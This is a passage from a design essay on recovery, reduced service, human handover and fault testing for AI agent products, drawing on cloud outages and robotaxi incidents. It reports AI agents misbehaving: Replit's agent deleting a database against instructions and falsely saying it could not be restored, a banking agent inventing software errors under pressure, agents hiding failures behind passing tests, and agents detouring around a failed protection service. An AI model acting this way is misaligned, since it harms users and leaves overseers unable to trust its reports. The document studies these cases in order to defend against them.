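Much of the approach to recovery in agent products comes from research on internet services in the early 2000s. In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) argued that a program should stop only by crashing and start only by recovering. Crashes will happen anyway, so the program has to survive them, and a separate shutdown procedure adds little. A clean restart may not even be faster. In their informal timings, Windows XP took 61 seconds to restart cleanly and 48 seconds after a crash.

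In this design, programs keep important data in dedicated stores, so a restart doesn't lose it. Every call has a timeout, and every claim on a resource expires unless the program renews it. Each request is labeled with how long it remains valid and whether it is safe to repeat. A switch outside each component can stop it without relying on the component's code. Recovery code runs at every start, so it gets regular use. A prototype that restarted small components separately completed 78% more requests under injected faults than a version that didn't.

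Some of this transfers well to agents. An external switch would have helped the user whose agent kept deleting emails after she told it to stop. Claims that expire would release a test environment if the agent holding it crashed.

But Candea and Fox limited their proposal to a single installation inside one data centre, running short tasks, and said that most requests must be safe to repeat. An agent may work for hours and act on other companies' systems, which its operator can't restart. Many of its useful actions, such as sending a message or placing an order, aren't safe to repeat. When an operation isn't safe to repeat, Candea and Fox suggest rolling it back, compensating for it, or accepting the inconsistency.

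They also exclude errors in the data itself, so their method wouldn't free a session whose saved history contains a flagged message.

Crash-only software belongs to a wider programme called recovery-oriented computing. Fox, in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002), treats hardware faults, software bugs and operator errors as facts to cope with. He starts from the standard formula for availability,

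availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR),

where MTTF is the mean time to failure and MTTR is the mean time to repair. If a service fails every 100 hours and takes an hour to repair, its availability is about 99.0%. Halving the repair time raises this to 99.5%, exactly as much as doubling the time between failures would. Repair time is also easier to measure, because nobody has to wait years for a failure.

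Fox adds that short outages bother users less. The auction site eBay had a 280-minute outage in April 2002, and he calculates that one six-minute outage a week would have given the same availability with much less bad publicity. This reasoning does not hold when failures have external effects. An agent that spends six minutes paying every supplier twice could cost far more than one that does nothing for 280 minutes. A product team therefore needs to measure both how long each failure lasts and how many external actions it leaves duplicated, missing or uncertain.

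The programme also developed an undo facility for service operators. *Undo for Operators*, by Brown and Patterson, describes an email system that lets an operator rewind to a point before an error, repair the cause, and replay what users did in the meantime. The system tracks differences that users could notice and compensates for them. An agent product could replay its users' requests in the same way, but the model might respond with different actions. The operator would need to compare those actions with the record of what the agent had already done.

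### When the repair tools fail too

These methods work only if a person or program can reach the failed system. In each of the three outages below, a safeguard and an ordinary failure together removed some of that access.

| Outage | Safeguard | Ordinary failure | Intervention that ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, October 2021 | Name servers withdrew their routes when they couldn't reach the data centres | A maintenance command cut the company's internal network | Engineers entered the data centres and restarted systems |
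| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Disk encryption required a recovery key | A faulty update made Windows crash at startup | Staff unlocked machines and removed the faulty file |
| AWS, October 2025 | A check on the age of network plans, and a clean-up of old ones | One program ran unusually slowly | Operators repaired the records by hand |

Facebook's outage began with routine maintenance on the routers that connect its data centres. A command disconnected the data centres from one another and from Facebook's name servers, which turn web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but it had a bug. According to Communications of the ACM, the name servers were designed to stop advertising themselves to the internet if they couldn't reach the data centres. That is sensible when one location fails, because traffic can go elsewhere. This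 time all the name servers lost contact, so they all stopped advertising themselves, even though they still worked.

According to Facebook (2021), the loss of name servers also broke many of the internal tools that engineers used to investigate outages. The separate network for emergency access was down too, so Facebook sent engineers to the data centres. Strict security delayed them further, because the buildings are hard to enter and the equipment is hard to modify even with physical access. *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022) reports that the outage lasted about six hours.

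The CrowdStrike outage began on 19 July 2024, when an update to a safeguard, the company's Falcon security software, made Windows machines crash each time they started. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CrowdStrike System Outage* (2024) passed on a workaround that involved starting each machine in a restricted "safe mode". On many machines, the disk encryption program BitLocker required a recovery key first.

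CrowdStrike's *CS BitLocker recovery in Active Directory 2.0* (2024) recommends getting the recovery keys from a company's directory service, which stores records of accounts and devices. This works only if staff can reach the service. The Register quoted one administrator whose company had the fix but couldn't start its machines in safe mode because the keys were in a service staff couldn't access. If the server holding the keys has crashed and needs one of them itself, the company is in a circular wait until somebody finds another copy of that key.

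Companies with access to their BitLocker recovery keys still had to enter them on each machine. TechSpot reported that at Grant Thornton Australia, where hundreds of PCs and more than 100 servers had crashed, an engineer saved time by scanning the 48-character keys with a barcode reader. CrowdStrike later published a way to reach safe mode without a key. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* quotes a researcher who found that the method worked on a virtual machine.

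The AWS outage of 19 October 2025 had a subtler cause, which AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes. A program called the Planner regularly produces plans, which are lists of network addresses for DynamoDB, AWS's database service. Three independent programs, called Enactors, apply these plans.

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one, as it should, but then ran into long delays.
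2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced newer plans, and a second Enactor applied the latest.
3. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was out of date by this time.
4. The second Enactor ran its usual clean-up, which deleted the old plan and with it every address for the service.
5. Without an active plan, no Enactor could apply another one.

AWS had designed the Enactors with as few dependencies as possible so that they could help recovery in any scenario. But all three worked on the same records, so the damaged state stopped all of them. Operators restored the addresses by hand about two and a half hours after the outage began. Partway through the recovery, AWS had to repair some of its internal tools with temporary measures before it could continue.

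The outage also blocked other ways to get help. Some customers couldn't sign in. AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but a system that supplied account information returned invalid responses, which locked legitimate users out of the site. AWS had designed the site to ignore that system only when it didn't respond.

Some customers' data warehouses stayed stuck for longer. When their login credentials expired during the outage, automation tried to replace the machines they ran on. AWS couldn't start new machines at the time, so the warehouses remained in a "modifying" state and couldn't answer queries. Staff finished restoring them about 28 hours after the outage began.

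After DynamoDB recovered, the system that manages AWS's physical servers became overloaded while renewing its expired claims on them, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering it. Brown and Patterson had warned in *Rewind, Repair, Replay* that automated systems can almost always reach states that need a person, and that people are most likely to make mistakes in these states, especially when automation has left them with little practice.

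### When the agent is wrong about recovery

A working recovery path helps only if someone tries it. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted software investor Jason Lemkin's production database after he had told it to make no changes. The agent told him the data couldn't be restored, but he tried a rollback anyway and it worked.

A model can produce such a statement without testing any backup. The product should therefore have a screen that lists the available restore points directly from the backup system and lets the user start a restore without going through the agent.

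### A checklist for an independent recovery path

Designers can check whether a recovery tool is independent by listing everything it needs, including its login, network, name servers, storage and the person who runs it, then crossing out whatever the failure would take away. If the tool can't run on what remains, it needs another way to run that doesn't depend on the crossed-out items.

- **Separate credentials.** Keep at least one emergency account that doesn't use the normal login service and that the agent can't read or use. Its credentials must last longer than a plausible outage without renewal.
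- **Separate network and tools.** Make sure that somebody can reach the system when its main network and name servers are down. Keep the instructions and contact details somewhere that doesn't depend on them either.
- **Separate storage.** Keep backups and recovery keys outside the system they restore, preferably in an account with a different administrator. CrowdStrike's *BitLocker recovery in Microsoft environments using IBM BigFix* (2024) advises storing recovery keys in several secure places. One should be readable without the company's servers.
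- **Backups that the agent can't delete.** The agent's credentials may allow it to add a backup but not to change or remove one. Keep backups for longer than it takes to notice damage. If somebody reviews the data weekly and backups last three days, the last good copy may be gone before anyone looks for it.
- **A record that a restore doesn't erase.** Store the log of external actions, their keys and the list of used approvals apart from the agent's checkpoints. After a restore, compare the log with the outside services before the agent resumes.
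- **A stop control outside the agent.** It should end the process and revoke the agent's access without needing the model to cooperate. Actions already in progress then have unknown outcomes, so somebody has to check them.
- **Emergency access that is limited.** Allow only the actions that recovery needs, end the access automatically after a set time, and alert a second person when somebody uses it. Decide in advance how long it may take to open, since security that takes hours to get through will prolong an outage.
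- **Emergency access that is logged.** Don't make access wait for a central log that may itself be down, or the product will repeat the mistake of the freeze that needed a report. Write the entry to separate local storage first and copy it to the central log later.

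## Designing reduced service and handover to people

Repairs can take hours, and in the meantime somebody has to decide what the agents may do. Running them as normal may be unsafe, but stopping all of them also stops work that the failure doesn't affect. Graceful degradation is a middle option, in which a system that has partly failed gives up some functions in a planned order and keeps the rest. For an agent, this means a sequence of levels, each with fewer permissions than the one before.

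### Four levels of service

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, divides an agent's tools into those that read, propose and execute. It sets the allowed tools, required evidence and budgets separately for each degree of autonomy. When something fails, a product can use the same division in reverse, removing the tools that execute first and then those that propose. The levels below also separate actions that the product can undo from those it can't.

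| Level | Enter when | The agent may | The product saves | Who gets a notice | Leave when | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full action | Every safeguard gives verdicts | Do everything its permissions allow | The normal log and checkpoints | Nobody | A safeguard or a needed service fails | None |
| Reversible actions only | The check on irreversible actions is failing, or an action has an unknown outcome | Read, and take actions that the product can undo | A checkpoint on entry, and the way to undo each action | The user, through a label on the screen | The check is healthy again and no outcome is unknown | 4 hours |
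| Reading and drafting only | Undoing has become unreliable, or the model keeps refusing | Read, and prepare actions for later approval | Drafts, with the version of the data behind each one | The user and the operator on call | The cause is gone, or a person approves the drafts | 1 working day |
| Stop and hand over | A time limit has run out, or the records contradict each other | Start nothing new | A handover record | A named person, who must acknowledge it | That person chooses a level | 30 minutes to acknowledge, then the next person |

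The time limits are only starting points. When one runs out, the agent should move down a level or go to the next person, but never move up a level. A timer that restored full action after four hours would do so even if the safeguard were still broken.

Every level also has to keep a few actions available, such as saving work, checking the outcome of an earlier action and contacting a person. Otherwise, it could have the same fault as the freeze that blocked its own incident report. The reduction should be as narrow as the failure, so one uncertain payment should restrict the agent only on that order.

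The right sequence depends on the product. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) contrasts a support assistant, which offers a limited answer, with a safety-critical controller, which halts. In its design, the software also records the reduced level of service so that nobody mistakes it for normal operation.

Driverless cars had levels like these before agents did. An analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, lists five degraded states for Cruise's robotaxis. With a harmless fault, a car could work until the end of its shift. With a tolerable fault in a safety system, it finished its current trip under stricter limits, took no new trips and returned for repair. The three states for more serious faults were, in order of severity, pulling over, slowing to a stop away from junctions, and stopping in its lane. Agents would also benefit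 from an intermediate level in which they finish their current job and take no new ones.

### Losing a safeguard must never widen permissions

At a reduced level, an agent should be able to do only what it could also do with every safeguard working. Let *P*(*S*) be the set of actions the product permits when the safeguards in *S* are working. If *S*′ contains only some of those safeguards, then

*P*(*S*′) ⊆ *P*(*S*).

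A product can break this rule by accident. Suppose an agent sends files to customers through a service that scans them for personal data. The service goes down, so the agent attaches a file to an ordinary email instead. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) studies this kind of recovery, where a protection service fails and the agent's normal replanning leads it to an unprotected route. It treats losing protection, completing the task, and completing the task with protection in place as separate outcomes. A team that counted only completed tasks would record the unscanned email as a success.

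Designers can fix this by attaching the rule to the effect instead of the tool. The rule "No file leaves the company without a scan" covers email, chat and all uploads, not just files sent through one upload tool with a built-in scanner.

The rule also limits when a product can fail open, which means allowing actions when a check is unavailable. The check might have blocked some of those actions, so the product needs another limit in its place, such as restricting the agent to a disposable copy of the data or setting a low spending ceiling.

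### Why entry and exit thresholds should differ

Suppose a product counts how many checks in each batch of 50 end without a verdict from its classifier. It switches to reduced service when five or more fail this way, and returns to full service when fewer than five do. If the true failure rate stays at 10%, a batch has at least five failures 57% of the time, so the product would switch after about half of all batches. Each switch interrupts work, and each return to full service exposes more tasks to the fault.

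A stricter exit condition prevents this. If the product leaves reduced service only after two batches in a row with at most one failure each, a classifier stuck at a 10% failure rate has about a 0.1% chance of passing, while one that has recovered to 0.1% passes 99.8% of the time. Engineers call this gap between the entry and exit thresholds hysteresis, and a thermostat uses it to avoid switching a boiler on and off every few seconds. The stricter condition delays the return to full service by at least 100 checks.

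If the reduced level blocks every action that needs the classifier, the classifier receives no requests, so the product can never complete the 100 checks its exit condition requires and stays stuck at that level. To prevent this, the product should send the classifier harmless test checks at a steady, low rate while it is at a reduced level.

An exit condition also has to measure the thing that failed. *SafeHarness* (2026), a security design for agents, lowers permissions by one level each time it has to roll back an unsafe action. It removes destructive tools first, then network tools, then tools that run code, until the agent can only read. It restores one level after a set number of consecutive safe actions, for example five. That may suit its purpose of containing attacks, but five successful file reads would not show whether a payment service had recovered.

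### The argument against fallbacks

Amazon almost never uses fallbacks, by which it means switching to a different mechanism to get the same result. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* argues that such code is hard to test because it runs only when something else has already failed. A bug in it can stay hidden for months or years, until the engineers who wrote it have forgotten how it works. Amazon has usually gained more by making the main path reliable.

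Its main example is an outage from around 2001. The shopping site had begun to show shipping speeds, which it read from a cache on each web server. If a cache failed, that server fell back to querying the supply-chain database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, and the combined queries locked up the database. The whole website went down, and so did every fulfilment centre in the world, because they used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have lost the shipping speeds.

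The story is an argument against fallbacks more than against reduced service. The web servers kept trying to deliver the full page in a more resource-intensive way, when leaving out shipping speeds would have put less load on the database. Reduced service for an agent should likewise put less load on the parts that remain. Limiting the agent to drafting usually does this, since it removes payments and deletions. But if the same small team must approve every draft, the load only shifts to that team.

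The objection about rarely used code still applies to every level. AWS says that when a fallback is essential, a team should run it in production as often as possible. Some levels are easy to run often. For example, a shop with 2,000 refund cases a day could send a random 2% of them through the drafting level, with staff approving each draft. If a bug affected one in twenty cases at that level, there would be an 87% chance of it affecting at least one of the 40 cases sent on the first day. For the same reason, a substitute model that answers refused requests every day is safer than one kept for emergencies.

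Using the reduced level every day tests its code, but doesn't test it under full load. Amazon's fallback also worked as long as caches failed one at a time. A team therefore needs to work out separately what happens when every session enters the reduced level at once.

### Continuing on the last known good state

A system with static stability avoids the switch by keeping a local copy of what it needs, so it continues working when something it depends on fails. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* describes how this works in EC2, its service for renting virtual machines. Each physical server stores the information it needs to route network traffic. If the system that sends out changes fails, existing traffic continues and the server runs the same code as usual. AWS also sends the virtual machines their login credentials in advance, and the credentials are valid for many hours,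 so a short interruption in delivery has no effect.

An agent product can keep local copies of its tool descriptions, policies and permission lists in the same way, but the copies receive no updates. AWS notes that a server may miss a new machine or firewall rule during a failure. Missing a newly granted permission usually only delays the agent, but missing a withdrawal lets it do something that somebody has just forbidden. If a company withdraws ten permissions a day, a list that is six hours old wrongly includes two or three of them on average.

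An old permission list is unsafe in at least these cases.

- **The action can't be undone.** Reading a shared document on yesterday's permissions may be acceptable, but paying an invoice isn't.
- **Somebody may be withdrawing permissions because of the incident.** If the permission service is down because a security team has disconnected it, the missing updates are likely to be the important ones.
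- **The permission has no end date.** *Always-On Agents* warns that a stored credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse, and that nothing in a typical agent stops an expired permission from authorising a tool call.

A product can handle these cases by limiting how old the saved list can be for each kind of action, such as 24 hours for reading, one hour for reversible changes and five minutes for payments. When the list is too old for an action, the agent moves down a level. Sending a short list of withdrawn permissions by a separate route would allow longer limits. The saved list should only narrow what the current level permits.

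### When stopping causes harm

The last level assumes that an agent can stop safely, but a Cruise robotaxi caused serious harm while trying to do so in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked, hit her at 18.6 mph and stopped with her underneath. A fraction of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

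The pullover was a safety measure. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over and staying still according to the type of collision. According to Exponent, the car's laser sensors could detect little more than the pedestrian's raised leg just before the impact, so the software wrongly recorded a collision from the side. It therefore chose the milder response, pulling over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre should end, but a map error caused the software to reject that position. Exponent found no sensor or computer failure and no software fault that could have contributed.

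The car ended the manoeuvre because of a much simpler signal. One wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which triggered a degraded state that made the car stop. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. Koopman argues that it should have waited briefly for them. He also argues that a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for such a stop, is at best relative. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design.

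Cruise changed the software so that a car would stay still in the same situation, and recalled 950 vehicles. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare to find in ordinary driving tests. Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, closed its investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

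Staying still can also cause harm. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, which produced the backlog of confirmation requests described earlier, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. The county's transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

Stopping an agent can mean starting no new actions, which the product can do immediately without knowing much about the situation. It can also mean moving to a supposedly safe state, for example by rolling back a database or closing an account. That move is a new action, and it relies on the same view of the situation that may be wrong. If an agent crashes halfway through moving a database, an automatic rollback could delete orders that customers have placed since the move began.

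The product should stop new actions first, then read the current state from a source that doesn't share the original fault. It should finish or roll back a half-finished operation only if that reading matches its own record. Otherwise, it should wait for a person. The designer has to work out beforehand how long each operation can be left half-finished and what to do when that time runs out.

### Agents that invent an outside problem

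A person who takes over has to learn what went wrong, and the agent may give a false account. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes an early test of a banking agent that ran on GPT-4o. A user threatened that the model's connection would "die" unless it revealed billing information. The agent replied with three invented software errors, complete with memory addresses. When the user then offered to verify their identity, it carried on normally.

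The researchers then tested the agent on requests it could not fulfil. Its rules required it to help the customer but blocked the step needed to do so. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. Over nine pressure levels, the researchers progressively removed the honest replies available to the agent, such as admitting to being an AI, citing a policy or taking back an earlier statement.

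In 360 turns at the four lowest levels, the agent never invented an outside problem, though it sometimes broke other rules, such as by revealing data or dropping its assigned role. The researchers also ran eight sessions of 60 turns at two of the higher levels, and the agent invented problems in six of them. Sessions averaged 3.5 turns with an invented problem at the lower of these two levels and 17.75 at the higher. In a separate session at the lower level, the agent blamed a slow "hand-off" to a billing module, although its instructions mentioned only a loading screen.

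Correct information didn't always help. The agent used the customer's real balance when the researchers inserted it before the agent had invented anything. After one invented explanation, it used the balance only partly, and in all four trials with two or more, it ignored the balance. Each of these conditions had a single trial. In two of the four failures, the agent also had instructions not to retract anything, which gave it a reason to ignore the correction.

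The inventions seem less spontaneous than Rodríguez and colleagues claim, because some of the pressure levels gave the agent permission to offer plausible explanations and hinted at the strategy. The study tested only one model, which is now old, so it can't show how often current agents do this. It does show that an agent can give a fluent, specific explanation that is wrong.

Of the five banking roles, only the compliance officer invented nothing at the lower of the two levels, which may be the most useful result for designers. That role could say "I am not authorised to comment" and stay in character. Designers should likewise give the agent a true sentence it can use at each reduced level, such as "I can't complete this refund now, so I'm passing it to a colleague."

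The product should also keep unnecessary pressure out of the agent's instructions. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), agents given an impossible task and urgent instructions came to treat a firm rule as negotiable. Without the urgency, the same conflict led to an honest refusal. The surrounding software can enforce a deadline without putting a countdown in the prompt. Agents can also hide failures without inventing explanations. According to *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), a coding agent may conceal a failure behind passing tests, so staff shouldn't take its reported success as proof either.

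### A handover record built from logs

The software around the model should write the handover record from its own logs. The record then doesn't depend on the agent's account, and the software can write it even when a classifier blocks every request to the model.

| What the record contains | Where the product gets it |
|---|---|
| The worst known consequence so far, and the time by which somebody must act | Tool results and task settings |
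| The original request and who made it | The first message and the login record |
| The current level, when it began and what triggered it | The log of level changes |
| Completed outside actions, with reference numbers | The tool log |
| Actions with unknown outcomes, with their idempotency keys | Planned actions that have no recorded result |
| Restrictions in force and approvals already used | The stores that hold them outside the conversation |
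| The exact error from each failing part | The error logs |
| What the person can do next | The permissions for that person's role |
| The agent's own summary, labelled as unverified | The model, if it is available |

Rodríguez and colleagues also suggest, but haven't tested, using a second model to compare the agent's statements with the software's records. It would flag mismatches, such as a claimed billing timeout when the log shows a successful reply. The flag would appear beside the agent's summary.

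A record also has to reach the right person in time. At Cruise, remote staff saw and heard the collision almost immediately, but the company's crisis team learned about the dragging only about six hours later, when a member retrieved the data. For more than an hour and a half of that time, Cruise classified the accident as minor. The first clips from the car ended before the dragging. The full video was ready at 2:14 am, but the system didn't notify anyone until 6:28, after the rest of the car's data finished uploading.

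Koopman recommends deciding in advance what each team must pass on, and highlighting bad news, especially injuries. An agent product can follow this by putting the worst known consequence at the top of the handover record, sending it before the rest is complete, and alerting someone else if the first person doesn't acknowledge it.

### Redesigning a refund agent

Suppose a shop uses an agent to refund faulty goods and sets the following rules, each of them reasonable. A classifier screens every request to the model. If a refund has no confirmed result, the shop blocks further refunds on that order and keeps the session, so that nobody loses track of the payment. A case can enter the staff queue only with a summary from the agent, so that staff don't receive incomplete cases.

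A customer wants a $120 refund for a steam cleaner that gave off fumes when its cleaning fluid mixed with bleach. The agent sends the refund at 14:00, and three things go wrong.

1. The payment company makes the refund, but its reply gets lost. The request times out after 30 seconds.
2. A long error message fills the context window, and the product compacts the history. The summary keeps "customer is owed $120" but drops the fact that a request has gone out, along with its key.
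3. The summary shortens the complaint to "customer mixed bleach and cleaning fluid to make toxic gas". The classifier wrongly flags this sentence and refuses every later request.

The agent can no longer act, and it can't write the summary that the staff queue requires. The product can't remove the flagged message because it is now part of the only history left. Nor can the product discard the session while a payment is open. If the customer starts a new chat about the order, the product reopens the old session. Only an engineer with database access can unblock the case.

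Recovery would have been possible if any one of these failures hadn't happened. Without the refusal, the agent could have asked staff for help. Without the compaction, the product could have removed the flagged message and kept the payment key. And if the refund hadn't timed out, the customer could have started a new chat.

Summaries often drop details like these, as the compaction experiments showed. Here, "customer is owed $120" could also lead the agent to attempt a second payment.

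The new design makes three changes before anything fails. The product records each refund and its key before sending the refund. After every compaction, it adds any open refund and the active restrictions back into the context. The staff queue also accepts records that the software writes without the agent. The levels then apply to this one order.

| Level | Limits | What happens in this case |
|---|---|---|
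| Full action | One refund per order, up to $200. The request times out after 30 seconds. | The agent sends the refund at 14:00. One unknown outcome is enough to move the order down a level. |
| Reversible actions only | No payments, and 10 minutes at most. The product checks the refund's status 30 seconds, 2 minutes and 5 minutes after the timeout. | The first two status checks get no answer. The agent reserves a replacement cleaner, which staff can cancel. After the compaction, the product restores the refund's details. At 14:03 the classifier refuses a request, and a substitute model refuses it too. Two refusals move the order down. |
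| Reading and drafting only | No changes to the order, two model requests, and 15 minutes at most. Status checks continue. | The product opens a new context with only the order number, amount, policy and open refund. The agent drafts a note to staff. The customer receives a fixed message that the shop is confirming the refund. |
| Stop and hand over | A staff member has 15 minutes to acknowledge, then the shift manager gets the case. The customer hears again within an hour. | At 14:18 the status is still unknown, so the software sends its record to staff. A staff member finds the refund on the payment company's own site and closes the case. |

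If a status check had confirmed the refund earlier, the product would have recorded the result and told the customer. If the payment company had replied that no refund existed, the product would have sent it once more with the same key. The order returns to full action only when the payment's outcome is known and two model requests in a row have passed the classifier. During opening hours, the case reaches staff within about 25 minutes of the timeout. At night, the fixed message tells the customer when staff will be back.

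These limits suit one failed refund but not a general outage. If the shop handles 200 refunds an hour and the payment company is unavailable for an hour, staff could receive 200 cases, which would take 20 hours at six minutes each. The design needs a separate rule for shared faults. When ten orders lose contact with the same service within five minutes, the product opens one incident for all of them and extends the time limit for the reversible level to 24 hours.

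The product also queues new refunds without sending them. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation* similarly suggests that when a database can't accept writes, a service can keep answering queries from copies and store new writes until the database recovers. When the payment company recovers, the product checks the open refunds at ten per minute, then sends the queued ones at the same rate. Staff receive only the cases whose outcome is still unknown.

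The records are now the most important dependency. If the product can't record a refund and its key, it must not send the refund, because after a timeout nobody could reliably tell what happened. The agent can still read the order and draft a reply, and the customer gets the fixed message.

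## Testing combinations of safeguards and failures

The refund agent got stuck only because a lost reply, a poor summary and a false alarm happened together. A team that tested these failures one at a time would have seen the shop recover from each. Tests therefore have to combine failures with one another and with the safeguards that respond to them.

### Mishandled errors in older systems

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen user-reported failures in five data systems, including Cassandra, HBase and Redis. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, which usually meant that all or most users lost normal access. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. Only 25% of the other failures involved faulty error handling.

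Many of the mistakes were simple. In 35% of the catastrophic failures, the error-handling code ignored the error, shut the system down over an error it was never meant to catch, or contained an unfinished "TODO". In another 23%, any test that ran the error-handling code would have exposed the fault. Yuan and colleagues suggest starting from each piece of error-handling code and working backwards to a test that reaches it. In an agent product, error-handling code includes the code that handles a refusal, an unreadable verdict, a failed compaction or an unanswered approval request.

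One failure in the HDFS file system combined a safeguard with an ordinary fault. A client with faulty memory read good copies of the data but wrongly reported them as corrupt. The central server accepted the reports without checking them and marked the data as unrecoverable for everyone.

Of the 198 failures in the study, 77% took more than one event to trigger, and the order of events mattered in 88% of those. But 90% took no more than three events, and developers could reproduce 77% of all 198 failures in a unit test, without a large installation. Small tests that try a few events in different orders are therefore likely to find such failures. The study can't show how often error handling fails, because it left out the errors that software handled correctly.

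### Cloudflare's off switch

Recovery tools need the same tests. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare, whose network protects and delivers websites, was raising a memory limit in its firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool didn't support the new limit, so engineers turned the tool off with a killswitch, which quickly disables a rule that is causing problems.

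According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers followed the standard procedure for the killswitch. They had used it several times before, but never on a rule with the action "execute", which runs another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, but a later line of code looked for the rule's results and crashed when it found none. The affected customers, who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves, got errors on nearly every request for about 25 minutes. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes this as being "burned by a system designed to improve reliability".

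The bug had gone unnoticed for years because it occurred only when the killswitch was applied to an "execute" rule on the older version of Cloudflare's proxy. A test that applied the killswitch to each type of rule on each version of the proxy would have found it. The change also reached every server within seconds because the system that distributed it had no gradual rollout.

### A plan with 192 cases

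A test plan for an agent product can start from three lists.

- Six safeguards: a request classifier, an action check, a required approval, a spending cap, a freeze on writes and a retry limit.
- Eight ordinary failures: a timeout, a crash, a lost message, a duplicate message, a full context window, a summary that omits something important, a false alarm and an absent approver.
- Four points in the agent loop: while the product builds the prompt, after the model replies but before the tool runs, after the tool acts but before the product logs the result, and while the product saves the session.

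Each test triggers one of six safeguards and injects one of eight failures at one of four points, which gives 192 cases. Some of these cases are impossible, and the team should record why it left them out.

All the other safeguards should stay on. In the earlier freeze example, a tester who replaced the reviewer with a program that approves everything would miss the stuck state.

A team that can't run all 192 cases can use pairwise coverage, which tests every pair of items from different lists at least once. This takes 48 tests, one for each pair of a safeguard and a failure, with the four points rotated through them. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) describes a review of 109 medical device recalls in which testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws. Results vary by type of software, and Kuhn, Kacker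 and colleagues (2009) give a range of 50–97% across studies. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore recommends testing combinations of four to six conditions where strong assurance matters.

Those figures mostly concern combinations of settings. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on the order of events, as an agent loop does. If a test includes two failures that can happen in either order, the team should test both orders.

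Even the full 192 cases miss any stuck state that needs two failures, or two safeguards activating at once. If each failure can occur at any of the four points, there are 480 cases with two safeguards and one failure, and 2,976 with one safeguard and two failures. The team can use the state map to choose which of these to test. For each test that passes, the team finds the exit the system used, lists what that exit depends on, and adds a failure that removes the exit.

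In the refund case, the first test combines the block on further refunds with a lost reply. It passes because the agent asks staff for help. That works only if the classifier accepts the request, so the second test adds a false alarm from the classifier. This test also passes, because the product removes the flagged message from the history. Removing it requires the original history, so the third test adds a compaction. The order then gets stuck, a failure that would be hard to find by trying combinations at random.

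In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends similar reasoning, based on lineage-driven fault injection. The tester starts from a successful outcome and asks which faults could have prevented it.

### How to inject the failures

Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure at a chosen moment. These five failures cover much of what left agents stuck in earlier examples.

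| Failure | How to inject it | The test passes if |
|---|---|---|
| False block | Make the classifier reject every request that contains one chosen harmless sentence | The session continues without the sentence or on another model |
| Lost summary | Replace the summary with one that omits a restriction and an open payment | The product restores both from storage outside the conversation |
| Duplicate message | Deliver the same approval or tool result twice | The action happens once, and the approval can't authorise another |
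| Missing approver | Send the request to an account that nobody reads | The product saves the work and passes the request to someone else on time |
| Crash between an action and its log entry | Kill the process after the outside service acts but before the product records the result | The product finds the completed action, or stops and reports that the outcome is unknown |

The tester has to decide how long each failure lasts. If the classifier rejects a sentence only once, the test shows that a retry works, but not that the product can recover when the classifier keeps flagging the conversation history. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes an injector that handles permanent, transient and intermittent faults separately. Some failures appear only in long sessions, but a tester can lower the compaction threshold instead of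 waiting for the context window to fill.

Whether an agent recovers from a false block matters as much as how often false blocks occur. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), 91.7% of the episodes that one guard blocked still reached a safe result, although most of these were attacks. Another guard interrupted ten harmless episodes, and all ten then failed.

The crash test needs the most care. Jarmak advises writing down the expected result beforehand, such as "the run resumes without creating a second ticket". The tester should use a specific event to trigger the kill, because a kill "two seconds into the step" could interrupt the process at a different point each time. If the process finishes normally before the kill, the trial is invalid and doesn't count as a pass. The test program also must not give the restarted agent information it wouldn't have in production.

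Jarmak also recommends testing a version with no protection against duplicates. This version should fail the test, and if it passes, the test is faulty. In Jarmak's demonstration, the unprotected version requested the same code merge twice and reported success, while the protected version requested it once, alerted a person and marked the run as failed.

When an agent doesn't recover, the tester should check what information it had. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into 1,191 runs of retail and airline tasks. In one type of fault, a tool reported that it had changed a booking when it hadn't. In 44 runs, the agent relied on false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. That evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in only 17 of these runs. In the other 27, the agent needed to look up the record first, because reading its context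 more carefully wouldn't have helped at that point. The product can do this lookup automatically.

### Preventing duplicates is not recovery

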